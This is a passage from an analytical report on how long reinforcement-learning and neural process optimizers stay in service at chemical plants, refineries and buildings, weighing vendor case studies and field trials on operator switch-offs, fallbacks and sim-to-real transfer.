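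Using an opaque optimizer can sometimes make the plant easier to understand. Sam Krueger, Baldwin's managing director, says in Power Magazine's *CCPI bears first fruit* that CombustionOpt helped staff see how fuel and air interact to affect NOx and slagging. He was speaking as NeuCo's partner in the project, but his claim is plausible. The software tried combinations that operators had been too busy to try, and its main screen showed which biases it had just moved, by how much, and how much weight it gave each objective. Operators could learn from this without knowing the network's internal weights.

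The survey therefore supports the view that upkeep and organization decide how long a controller lasts more than the view that opacity does. This evidence is not conclusive, because the respondents were mostly engineers and managers, who would know about a cancelled support contract but might not know why a night-shift operator had switched the controller off.

### Where the precedent breaks down

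These optimizers made small corrections to a boiler that other controls were already running. If an operator turned CombustionOpt off, the unit generated the same power, with slightly more NOx or ammonia, and safety systems still protected it. Operators could easily leave it on because its moves could do limited harm, or leave it off because nobody would notice the loss quickly. The same is true of an RL optimizer that only sends targets to MPC, but operators are likely to pay closer attention to one that replaces MPC.

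The boiler optimizers also did not use reinforcement learning. CombustionOpt's one-at-a-time trials resemble learning by trial and error, but they were aimed at an immediate improvement in NOx and did not train the software to accept a loss now for a benefit weeks later. The boiler record therefore cannot show how operators would respond to a policy that holds back yield to preserve a catalyst.

Many of these boilers ran at a steady load, which gave the optimizer time to make a change and measure the result. Powell, Fry and colleagues argue in *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping* that steady-state neural optimization worked well in the past but has to change because wind and solar power now force coal units to raise and lower their output more often. They developed networks that predict boiler behavior as load changes. The project's final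 report, which has the same title, says that similar methods were running on five other units when the work ended in 2023, with six more scheduled. These newer optimizers are a better match for a refinery unit that rarely runs at a steady load, but they have not been in service long enough to show how many will last.

Owners of NOx optimizers also had a less lasting commercial reason to pay for maintenance than owners of refinery optimizers. A NOx optimizer loses much of its value when regulators require the plant to install a catalytic reactor, whereas a refinery optimizer that increases the yield of a valuable product stays useful for as long as the product sells.

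Chemical plants, which also began using neural controllers in this period, would be a closer comparison. EPRI mentions that Pegasus had industrial installations, mainly in chemical processes, and that Pavilion had withdrawn from the utility market. But EPRI surveyed only utilities, so its survival rates do not cover the chemical plants. The motive at those plants was profit, and their staff had more experience with linear MPC. A count of how many still ran their neural controllers five or ten years later would therefore be a better guide to the fate of RL optimizers than any data from power-station boilers.

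## What owners and vendors report from plants run by reinforcement learning

Nobody seems to have published a count of RL optimizers still in use some years after installation. There are case reports instead, and suppliers wrote or paid for nearly all of them. The reports are still useful because they describe operators who work alongside a closed-loop optimizer every day and can turn it off.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

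The fullest account concerns one distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The business belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The column's optimizer is Yokogawa's FKDPP, which learns a policy from a small number of simulated trials.

Waste heat and steam both heat the column. Its liquid level has to stay steady to keep the product pure, and it has to use as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Operators balanced these two aims by hand with two valves. They adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 account that Yokogawa sponsored. Changes in the weather upset the balance. Plant staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they had tried and failed to automate the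 valves with the DCS and APC.

Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's user conference that the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well. It looked instead for a task that still needed frequent operator action. That choice was sensible, but it meant the operators could compare the RL optimizer with manual work but not with a working MPC controller. Their acceptance of it is therefore weak evidence of what will happen at a refinery where RL replaces MPC.

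The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. The team trained FKDPP on a simulator of the column and checked its moves against plant data. Control Global reports that engineers trained the model further if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. According to Yokogawa (2022), the checks also covered whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. The controller had therefore been tested for whether people could understand it before it reached the plant, and operators might react differently to one that had not.

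Before closing the loop, the plant ran FKDPP in advisory mode for six months. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the settings they accepted into the DCS. If FKDPP made recommendations as often as operators had been adjusting the valves, the operators reviewed about 17,500. The companies do not report what share the operators rejected, which would be a good field measure of how often operators disagree with an RL optimizer.

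FKDPP then ran the two valves in closed loop from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Over those 35 days (840 hours), operators never took manual control and the plant made no off-spec product.

#### Operators who asked to stop it

The record was clean partly because operators asked before they acted. In Yokogawa's interviews, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it operated the valves in ways they had not thought of. Six months of reviewing the software's advice had not removed this unfamiliarity, which Westin also measured among air traffic controllers.

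Since nobody took over, the operators who called to ask to stop the optimizer must have been refused or changed their minds. At most sites, an operator could switch it off without asking. If "several" calls means three, operators wanted to stop the optimizer about 31 times a year, and if it means five, about 52 times. Yokogawa's 2022 summary says that "basically, no human intervention was required", and *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) repeats that the controller worked without operator intervention. Neither mentions the calls, and a log of switch-offs would not have included them.

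Plant staff at Yokkaichi say operators are now comfortable letting FKDPP control the valves, and people learn by watching it make moves they would never have considered. If that is right, operators got used to FKDPP faster than they developed any complaints about it.

#### Four years of use

After the 35 days, the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance, and FKDPP control resumed in April 2022. Yokogawa (2023) reports almost a year of stable operation while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, with steam use 40% lower than under manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% is a share of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was half of the column's steam, the column as a whole used 20% less.

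By 2026, FKDPP had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and Sakura reported no model-related problems. Neglected linear controllers usually stop being useful sooner, but the Yokkaichi plant had not neglected FKDPP. Its team won the company president's award, and its engineers were still working on a new model to hold the level within 2% of target instead of 5%.

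The accounts disagree about how much upkeep the controller needed. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement and Donepudi and colleagues say that the same model kept running after a shutdown without retraining, but the interviews describe a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or the revision may have been small. The amount of upkeep matters because some power stations shut down their neural optimizers rather than pay for a revision.

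### What 35 days without a takeover can show

When an event has not happened during a test, statisticians can still estimate how common it might be. Suppose operators switch a controller off at a constant average rate of *r* times a day, and each switch-off is independent of the others. The chance of seeing none in *t* days is e^(−*rt*). This falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3, so the highest rate compatible with the test at 95% confidence is 3/*t*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For Yokkaichi, it gives

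3/35 × 365 ≈ 31 switch-offs a year

or one every 12 days. A controller that operators turned off every week would have had less than a 1% chance of passing the test.

The effect on the service factor depends on how long each switch-off lasts. Thirty-one switch-offs of two hours each would total 62 hours, less than 1% of the year. If each lasted two days, they would total 62 days, or 17% of the year.

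The same uncertainty makes it hard to compare the Yokkaichi result with the record of linear controllers. If linear controllers with 77% uptime were off for many short periods, it would be practically impossible for them to run for 35 days without a switch-off, and FKDPP's result would be a big improvement. If each was off once a year for 84 days, a 35-day test starting on a random day would miss the outage about two times in three, so many of them could match FKDPP's result.

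The trial also fits the assumptions poorly. Operators knew that others were watching and asked permission to stop, so the ordinary rate could be higher. The limit would also be too low if the companies had chosen the best 35 days afterwards. The later years could provide much stronger evidence. If operators never switched FKDPP off in four years of running, the rule of three would put the limit at 3/4 of a switch-off a year. Sakura's claim is narrower than a claim of no switch-offs, because an operator can turn off a model that has no problem.

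One surviving site is weak evidence of how long such controllers usually last, since a single installation could last four years even if only 5% of them did. Selective publicity weakens the evidence further. Suppose a supplier has ten installations, each with a 35% chance of lasting, the low end of EPRI's estimate for optimizers on coal units. The chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or about 99%, so the supplier would almost certainly have a success to present even if most of its customers had stopped using the product.

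### Larger units at Fadhili and Kawasaki

Yokogawa has since applied FKDPP to a much larger process, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated agents control a unit that washes acid gases out of natural gas with an amine solution, then uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. Yokogawa (2025) reports that amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and power use by about 5%, with a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. It calls these initial results and says a detailed evaluation is under way.

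Yokogawa gives no count of interventions and does not describe the control system that the agents replaced or supplemented. A fall from 100 interventions a day to 50, for example, would be significant but would still leave operators very busy. It is also unclear what counts as an intervention. Operators who adjust a valve by hand are not necessarily switching off the optimizer, and before the agents arrived there was no RL optimizer to switch off. Engineer Live's *AI agency* attributes the reduction to reports from operators, but it quotes none of them and gives the same savings as Yokogawa.

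Dividing the work among several agents might help if operators can stop one and leave the rest running. Yokogawa does not say whether they can. If the agents depend on one another, stopping one could upset the others, just as dropping a variable from a large MPC controller can upset the rest of the controller.

Another ENEOS company runs two learned systems at its Kawasaki refinery with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI firm. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) describes one that has adjusted nine valves on a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023. The other has adjusted 13 valves on a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). It monitors 24 key operating factors and keeps them stable when the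 refinery switches crude oils.

These systems may not be RL optimizers, because Preferred Networks does not say how they learned. They are still relevant because operators handed a large and difficult job to software that had learned it. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* confirms that both systems are in regular operation and claims that they outperform manual control. Neither company gives a service factor. ENEOS plans to work with Preferred Networks to sell the systems to others, so it has a supplier's interest as well as an owner's.

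The butadiene system went through more than a year of tests between a two-day trial in 2021 and continuous operation. Those tests and the six months of hand entry at Yokkaichi suggest that owners close the loop only after long testing. Projects that fail during testing never reach closed loop, so counts of switch-offs exclude them. Operators may therefore keep the surviving optimizers on longer than they would an average one.

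### Imubit's refineries

Imubit has by far the largest fleet among these suppliers. It claims over 100 closed-loop controllers deployed worldwide and more than seven years of closed-loop work. PCN Europe's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry* reports that Marathon Petroleum, HF Sinclair, Citgo and Oxbow Calcining spoke about its products at a company event. The count of deployed controllers would include any that customers have since stopped using, so a buyer cannot tell from it how many are on today. If they had lasted no better than the coal-plant optimizers in EPRI's survey, only 35–45 of 100 would still be running. There is no evidence that Imubit's customers have dropped that many.

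Imubit's *The Secret Ingredient to Process Optimization* (Buenemann, 2025) says that the most important people to convince are "the ones who have the power to turn it on and off", and that people, more than technology, are the largest barrier to a successful project. At Imubit's 2026 conference, one of its speakers said the company had started out as a black-box vendor. It now tells customers that its controllers always make the same move for the same inputs, which lets operators trust them.

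The best evidence on whether this works comes from Big West, the Utah refinery whose debutaniser column often flooded. *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond* (Legrande and McCloud, 2025) gives the views of both owner and vendor, since Legrande works for the refinery and McCloud for Imubit. The companies started with the debutaniser because it needed only a fairly simple model and staff intuitively understood the controller's moves. Senior operators checked the model's predictions, and during commissioning operators learned how to set limits and interpret the controller's adjustments. The column's throughput rose by 2%.

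Operators then began to copy the controller. They had been making one change, taking a sample and waiting for the result, but they saw that many small, simultaneous adjustments worked better. Legrande (2025) reports that the idea spread to consoles without an optimizer. The refinery also turned its models into a training simulator, on which operators competed for the best economic result. Westin and colleagues suggested that software should first imitate its user. At Big West, the operators instead moved towards the software's way of working, which also makes its moves less strange to them while keeping the improvement.

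Legrande and McCloud say that Big West has kept up "high application engagement", but give no percentage. Buenemann, in *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, describes what seems to be the same refinery and credits early operator training with keeping the controllers in use. She also reports that the yield gain on the catalytic cracker slowed after changes elsewhere in the refinery altered its feed, and that the joint team had to retrain the model. She does not say whether operators left the controller on in the meantime.

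#### Other ways to lose time in service

Operators can clamp an Imubit controller, just as they can an MPC controller. Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production* describes a control-room screen where operators can directly change the controller's constraints and move limits. Engineers can set the ranges for operators' constraint changes, which might prevent the worst clamping. A high service factor for an Imubit controller would still need the same check as one for an MPC controller.

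Optimizers that span several units can also disengage without an operator switching them off. Buenemann advises customers to build models so that an outage of one diesel stripper does not disengage the model for the whole diesel pool. If a model needs five units to be running, and each is independently available 97% of the time, it can run only 86% of the time, even if operators never switch it off.

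Imubit's accounts of upkeep are less consistent. *Naptha System Yield Optimization* says that upkeep takes minimal effort once the controller is in closed loop and performing well, but Hickey, Imubit's implementation engineer, advises in PTQ that long-term success needs a dedicated person at the plant. Her account fits the power-station record better.

### Who bears the cost of a switch-off

The best argument for the suppliers is that an optimizer can remove work that operators dislike. When an operator at Yokkaichi stops FKDPP, somebody has to go back to adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, a job that one of the plant's staff says everyone had wanted to automate. An operator who finds a move strange has to weigh that worry against a shift of tedious work.

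Operators often have no such reason to leave linear MPC on. If a column runs acceptably on its basic loops, switching MPC off loses the company some margin but makes little difference to the operator. Many of Imubit's cases are closer to this than to Yokkaichi. At a hydrocracker that processes 115,000 barrels a day, for example, staff had changed reactor temperature targets only daily or weekly. Imubit's *Hydrocracker Yield Improvement* puts the value of the controller there at $8–12 million a year, or 19–29 cents a barrel, which nobody would notice during a shift.

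| Unit | How people ran it before | What operators face after a switch-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yokkaichi butadiene column | Two valves adjusted every 15 minutes | The same work again |
| Big West debutaniser | Frequent adjustments because of unpredictable flooding | More adjustments, and probably more flooding |
| Catalytic cracker, apparently at Big West | Riser temperature changed about once a week | Almost no extra work |
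| Coker at a large US refiner | Supervisors and process engineers set coke-rate adjustments | Little extra work, which mostly returns to day staff |
| Hydrocracker | Temperature targets changed daily or weekly, above existing APC | Little extra work |

If workload matters as much as this suggests, operators would leave optimizers on longest in the first two cases. In the other three, they lose less by switching off, so keeping the optimizer on would depend more on trust and the engineers' attention. The coker's optimizer saved work for people who are not at the console, yet Buenemann reports excellent feedback from the coker's operators.

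Yokogawa also argued in its 2022 announcement that even where PID and APC run a process, experienced operators have to halt them and change settings by hand when, for instance, rain suddenly cools the plant. An optimizer that can keep running through such disturbances gives operators one less reason to switch it off when they are busiest. FKDPP controlled the column at Yokkaichi through a winter and a summer, which supports the claim for that column.

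The incentive also has a risk. Operators who have not worked the valves by hand for four years may keep a badly behaving optimizer on because they are no longer confident they can do better. A service factor close to 100% could then reflect lost skill as much as trust.

### Advice that operators enter themselves

Evonik Oxeno, Evonik's C4 chemicals business, has taken a more cautious approach. Chemical Processing reports that it uses AI models at sites in Marl and Antwerp to recommend operating conditions, which operators review before they change anything. The models draw on more than a million simulations that the company ran in advance. On a column that separates 1-butene, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after a dashboard based on one of these models came into use in late 2024. Evonik is developing a way to transfer the results to the control system automatically.

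Operators can stop using advisory software, such as a dashboard, by ignoring it rather than switching it off. Power-station engineers eventually did this with Ultramax, which only gave advice. Service factors don't record this kind of disuse, so advisory software can appear to have no switch-offs even when operators have stopped using it. Imubit argues that most AI suppliers remain in advisory mode because closed-loop control is hard, and an Evonik-style project does avoid the hardest test, which is whether operators will let the software act alone.

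Given the 6%, some of the savings that suppliers credit to autonomous control in the closed-loop cases might also come from better settings, whoever enters them. This could be checked for the column at Yokkaichi, where operators entered FKDPP's advice by hand for six months. If most of the 40% saving had already appeared in that period, closing the loop mainly saved labour, and a return to advisory mode would waste little steam. Operators would still have a good reason not to choose advisory mode, because it would require up to 96 rounds of data entry a day.

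### The missing failures and service factors

Manual operation was the baseline at Yokkaichi, Kawasaki and the Big West debutaniser. That is a fair comparison for an owner who had no better option, but it tends to produce large gains, because a person who can adjust one valve at a time every 15 minutes will do worse than almost any stable controller that adjusts two together. The comparisons can't show how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning rather than from automation itself. At the hydrocracker, where Imubit's controller ran on top of existing APC, the improvement may be better evidence of what RL adds, although Imubit, which sells the controller, measured it.

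Suppliers make general claims about time in service but give few numbers. Hickey says training increases uptime, and another contribution to PTQ says closed-loop optimization with RL enables "higher uptime". Neither gives a percentage, whereas Oil & Gas Journal published two averages for linear control two decades ago. The data should not be hard to find, since Imubit says it continuously measures how much its controllers narrow the gap between the plan and the plant's actual operation, and so presumably knows when they are on.

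The financial gains also depend on uptime, which is not reported. If the $8–12 million gain for the hydrocracker assumes the controller runs all the time, an uptime of 77% would reduce it to about $6–9 million.

None of the summaries in Imubit's long list of blog posts and case studies describes a controller that a customer abandoned. Neither the supplier nor the manager who approved the purchase has much reason to publish such a case. Some successes also go unpublished, because refiners compete and may not want to reveal how they run a unit. Abandonments are probably harder to find, since a supplier can publish a success without naming the customer.

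Because some cases are anonymous, readers may also count one plant several times. An older Imubit page names Big West in a debutaniser story that Buenemann now tells about an unnamed US refinery. Her 2025 article describes a "single-site US refiner" with a flooding tower and too wide a safety margin on the flash point of its diesel. This is probably Big West again, but the numbers do not match. The margin shrank from 5°F to 3°F in that article, while Legrande and McCloud report a reduction of 4–5°F. At least five published accounts of Yokkaichi describe the same column with two valves, and all of them come from Yokogawa, its subsidiary KBC or a magazine that Yokogawa sponsored.

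## Field trials with published measurements

Researchers have run smaller trials than the suppliers, but they publish how they measured the results, and they have reported some trials that went badly. Most of these trials took place in heating and cooling systems, where a bad control decision usually causes discomfort or wastes money. Even there, field tests are unusual. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies of RL for building control included a test in a real building.

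### The heating network at Darmstadt

The Technical University of Darmstadt has a research factory whose heating network resembles a small industrial one. Two gas-fired generators produce heat and electricity, a boiler adds more heat, and a storage tank stores or releases heat as needed. A second tank, the buffer, sits between this equipment and the users of the heat. The water at the top of the buffer should be 70°C when the factory is producing and 55°C when only the building needs heat.

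Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse what happened when an RL policy ran this network after being trained on a simulation of it. Every three minutes, the policy chose one of three options for each of the four components, such as charge, idle or discharge for the storage tank. The table compares the policy with the factory's rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three real days.

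| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average generator run (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

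In simulation, RL cost 18% less than the rules and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the real network, it cost 4% more than the rules and the temperature shortfall was three times as large. The cost difference is too small to be conclusive, because the two real runs began with the network in different states, and a warm tank at the start could lower the cost of a three-day run. The larger shortfall is harder to dismiss, because the shortfall under the rules was 1.1 K both in simulation and on the plant.

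The policy never started the second generator, so an operator would have seen it stand idle while the water was below its target temperature. The policy also kept the storage tank permanently active and often switched it between charging and discharging. Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may be less willing to accept a pattern so different from the familiar rules, though the study did not test this. Here an operator would have had good reason to go back to the rules, because the water would probably have been warmer at no extra cost.

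The policy also charged and discharged the storage constantly in simulation, where it did well. This makes the network react more slowly to disturbances, as a bigger tank would, which helps keep it stable. But it doesn't take advantage of changes in the electricity price, which is a main purpose of storage. Lademann and colleagues suggest that the policy lacked forecasts, that its reward may not have given enough weight to long-term costs, and that training discounted future rewards too heavily. An engineer could have identified these problems from the simulation without learning that the real water would be 3.5 K too cold.

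#### Why the simulation misled

RL training rewards any move that scores well on the simulator, even if it scores well only because the simulator is wrong. The Darmstadt team had calibrated its simulator against plant data, and in a two-day check the simulated totals were fairly close to the measured values, within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. But a two-day total can be close even if the simulator is wrong about how fast the top of a tank cools in half an hour, and the temperature shortfall depends on that rate.

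Several of the calibrated parameters also ended up at the edge of the range the team had allowed, which suggests errors in the model or the measurements. The amount of heat in the storage tank was uncertain too, because hot water sits in layers above cold and the tank has only three temperature sensors.

Rule-based control depends much less on a simulator. A rule that turns on the heat when a measured temperature drops too far will work whether the tank cools quickly or slowly. Linear MPC is in between, since it relies on a model but corrects its predictions with measured errors every cycle. The team's open data, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, include runs of both MPC and RL on the real network. For a refinery that already has MPC, comparing RL with MPC would be more useful than comparing it with rules.

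#### What the automatic fallback covered

The rule-based controller stayed in place as a fallback for the RL policy. It took over automatically if the temperature in the middle of the buffer left the range of 45 to 85°C during production, or 40 to 85°C when the factory was only heating the building. The RL policy resumed once the temperature was back in range.

These limits are far from the targets. The sensors are at different heights in the tank, but water a few degrees below 70°C is still unlikely to trigger a limit of 45°C. The fallback would protect the factory from losing its heat, but a shortfall of 3.5 K could continue until a person stepped in. Engineers could set a tighter limit, but control might then switch all day between two controllers that manage the storage tank very differently.

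Lademann and colleagues do not report how many times the fallback acted. They scored all three days, including any time under the fallback rules, so the RL results reflect the policy and its fallback together. Someone could probably count the handovers from the open data, which include monitoring at one-minute intervals.

### DeepMind and Trane's two buildings

RL transferred better to the cooling plants where DeepMind, Google and Trane tested BCOOLER, the controller which uses ten neural networks to search for settings. The trials, which Luo and colleagues published in 2022, remain among the longest with a published method. One site was a university plant that cools several buildings, and the other was a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

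Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller running the plant on alternate days. The team discarded data from the two hours after each change and compared hours with similar weather and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its own controller beforehand, so the savings might have been larger against a typical plant's controller. The measured savings were smaller in hot weather with a high load, when the equipment was close to full capacity and there were fewer workable settings to choose from.

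BCOOLER learned from the plants themselves, so it had no simulator errors to exploit, but the old controller had hardly varied its settings. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the same problem in data centres, where logs from routine rule-based control cover too few situations and actions for RL to learn from. For some relationships, Luo and colleagues got better results by training only on data from BCOOLER's own time in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. But a controller that needs such data has to run the plant before it performs well. Facility managers expected BCOOLER to match the normal controller within a few weeks.

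#### Every way control went back

Trane's controller ran each plant by default. BCOOLER's settings took effect only after an operator of the building management system flipped a switch, and that system could still change an unsafe setting before it reached the equipment. Luo and colleagues mention six ways control could return, or did return, to Trane's controller.

| Occasion | How control went back | Was BCOOLER's decision at fault? |
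| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternate days of the trial | On schedule | No |
| BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerance | Automatically | Not always, as some limits were too tight for either controller |
| BCOOLER found no permitted settings | Automatically | No, the limits conflicted or the software had a bug |
| Data were missing or wrong | The team sometimes found that BCOOLER had been "kicked out" | No, the data were |
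| Someone was uncomfortable with its recommendations | DeepMind or Trane could switch it off by hand | Not stated |
| The experiment paused in August at one site | Not stated | Not stated |

They give no counts, so it is impossible to say which of these mattered most. Only the fifth row describes anything like an operator's switch-off, and that option belonged to the developers and the supplier. The trials therefore provide little evidence of what a building's own staff would have done.

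The problems with limits would affect any learned optimizer. A facility manager could judge whether a situation was acceptable on seeing it, but had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some of the listed limits contradicted each other, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted actions. Others ruled out settings that the normal controller was using. An automatic fallback built on such a list can remove a learned controller for behaviour that everyone accepts from the old one. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax the limits, a solution that did not involve the neural networks.

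The time a controller spends off also depends on how it resumes. After a manual stop, Trane had to turn control back on, whereas the Darmstadt policy resumed by itself. If a controller drops out twice a week and resumes after ten minutes, it is off 0.2% of the time. If it waits 12 hours each time for someone to turn it back on, it is off 14% of the time.

#### Choices made for facility managers

RL methods often add up rewards far into the future, giving later ones less weight. Luo and colleagues used a fixed period instead, partly because they thought facility managers would find it easier to understand. A manager can check a forecast of energy use over the next 15 minutes against a meter, but can't check a discounted sum this way.

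They also used written rules to decide how many chillers to run, because that decision affects the plant for hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. This also let staff read the rules for one of the plant's most visible decisions. The plant also kept chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours, so staff didn't see large machines repeatedly start and stop without knowing why.

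Operators would seldom have had good reason to switch BCOOLER off while its data were sound. Luo and colleagues chart the limits for one site, where BCOOLER stayed within them about as often as the normal controller did. But an operator who watched only the cooling towers could easily have thought there was good reason to switch it off, because BCOOLER often increased their power use. It made the towers work harder to produce colder water, which saved more energy in the chillers than the towers' extra work consumed.

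### RL and MPC in the same house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with MPC in an occupied family home in Indiana. Each controller ran for a month, adjusting the thermostat of a heat pump every hour. Compared with the occupants' usual settings, MPC saved 18.1% of heating energy and RL saved 20.9%. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.80).

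Some of the savings came from keeping the house colder than the occupants preferred. Their preferred temperatures averaged 19.5°C, but the house averaged 19.1°C under MPC and 18.3°C under RL. After correcting for this, Mulayim and colleagues estimated savings of 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for RL, again with no significant difference between the two.

Occupants reported discomfort three times during the RL month. The first report came on the second day, when the controller had let the house get quite cold. The controller had begun by imitating the existing controls, much as Westin and colleagues recommend for winning trust, but it still drew this early complaint. At the time of the other two, the house was at 18°C, which the occupants had said they preferred for that hour, but they were still cold. The equivalent in a plant would be a limit or target that nobody had stated correctly.

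This RL controller was fairly transparent. It planned by prediction with the same simple thermal model as the MPC controller, so engineers could read what it had learned. One learned value was plainly wrong, since it implied that sunshine cooled the house. Being able to read the model helped the team find this error but did not prevent it. The training data contained little variation in temperature, which makes such values hard to learn. The thermostat also had its own sensor, in a different place from the controller's, and often stopped the heating earlier than the controller had planned.

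#### Downtime that nobody chose

Faults in the measurement system or the internet connection interrupted the RL controller five times, for a total of about seven days out of 30. It was available for about 77% of the month, which happens to equal Solomon's average for linear controllers on ethylene plants. None of the downtime came from anyone rejecting the controller, but an on/off log would not show the reason.

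Mulayim and colleagues also warn that a controller that keeps learning while it runs can learn from an action that never happened, if a command is lost but the software logs it as carried out. They recommend checking that the thermostat's setting changed. The same problem would presumably arise in a plant when an operator overrides a move and the optimizer doesn't record the override. The optimizer would attribute the effect of the operator's move to its own, its later moves could get worse, and operators would have more reason to override them.

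RL controllers trained on simulators sometimes transfer well. Mulayim and colleagues list a 30-day test, in a Swiss demonstration building, of a controller trained on a neural simulator that had to obey basic physics. The controller cut energy use by 26–32% without making the rooms less comfortable. The quality of the simulator probably matters a great deal.

### Oak Ridge and the value of a good alternative

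When someone switches off RL, the plant's loss depends on which control method replaces it. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024) reports three field tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory's commercial test building in Tennessee, one each of conventional control, modern rules published by ASHRAE (the American society of heating and cooling engineers), and RL. Compared with conventional control, the ASHRAE rules cut energy use by 45% and RL cut it by 66%.

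The researchers then used a calibrated model of the building to estimate savings over a full year, which were 42% for the ASHRAE rules and 54% for RL. RL therefore used 21% less energy than the rules over the modelled year, compared with 38% less in the field tests. The tests may have taken place in conditions that suited RL, or the model may have underestimated RL's advantage.

In both sets of figures, the ASHRAE rules achieved at least two-thirds of the RL saving. If this building's operators switched from RL to those rules, they would keep most of the benefit and have a controller they could understand, but they would lose all of the benefit if they went back to conventional control. An owner who expects frequent switch-offs could therefore gain more from improving the fallback controller than from explaining the RL.

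### Closer to hazardous plants

A limited search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 in water treatment or a process plant that logged operators' overrides of an RL controller. None of the water-plant work it found puts a model in control. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) applies RL methods at a working drinking-water plant, but only to make predictions. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) presents a model for comparing possible actions, which operators review before anything is done. The paper limits the model to this role because it was trained on records of ordinary operation. It learned which conditions tend to occur together, so it may not correctly predict what will happen when someone changes a setting.

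*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes DeepThermal, which learned to control combustion from one to two years of plant records. Its experiments in power stations lasted 1 to 1.5 hours. If operators switched such a controller off once a day on average, about 94% of 90-minute tests would still finish without a switch-off.

In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025), an RL controller kept a cyclotron particle accelerator tuned overnight without tripping an interlock. In one configuration, however, beam losses rose gradually until the team retrained the controller for half an hour the next day. As with the cold water at Darmstadt, performance declined too little to trigger automatic protection, so people had to notice and correct the problem.

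### Switch-offs that explanation would not prevent

An explainable controller does not necessarily work better than an opaque one. BCOOLER's ten networks were opaque, yet it saved energy and mostly respected its limits. Engineers could read the Indiana controller's model, but the model had the effect of sunshine backwards. At Darmstadt, the researchers could describe the policy's strategy and suggest why it had developed, but the water was still too cold. Operators may therefore switch off a controller because it transfers poorly to the real plant, a problem that has little to do with opacity. A better explanation might only make them surer that they were right to switch it off.

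The two causes should also look different in a log. If a simulator is wrong, the trouble should start in the first days of closed-loop control and affect every shift, including operators who liked the software. It should ease once engineers correct the simulator and retrain the policy. Objections to opaque moves would vary more between operators, and retraining might revive them by changing how the controller behaves. A plant could catch some transfer failures before operators have to by comparing predicted with actual performance and pausing the controller when the gap gets too large. At Darmstadt, a check on temperature shortfall would have compared a predicted 0.9 K with an actual 3.5 K.

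These trials are a poor guide to how often operators would switch off a controller in routine operation. Most lasted between a few hours and a few months, too short for staff to move on or maintenance to lapse. The people in charge also wanted the data, and a researcher who needs three full days of results has good reason to leave a controller running while the water is a few degrees too cold. An operator in a factory with customers waiting might switch it off within an afternoon. Operators might act even sooner on a unit where a bad control move could cause a release or a fire, but none of these trials tested a controller on such a unit.

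## Whether a switch-off is a safety check or an adoption failure

An operator at Darmstadt would have had good reason to switch off the heating network's RL policy, because the water was too cold. An operator who stopped BCOOLER because the cooling towers were using more power would have wasted energy. Both would count as time off in the service factor. Whether an owner should welcome switch-offs or try to prevent them depends on which kind is more common at the plant.

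### The case for a safety check

Operators have information that the controller does not. A colleague outside may report that a pump sounds wrong, or the operator may know that a fitter is about to isolate a valve. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including vibration readings and their own senses. ("Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment.)

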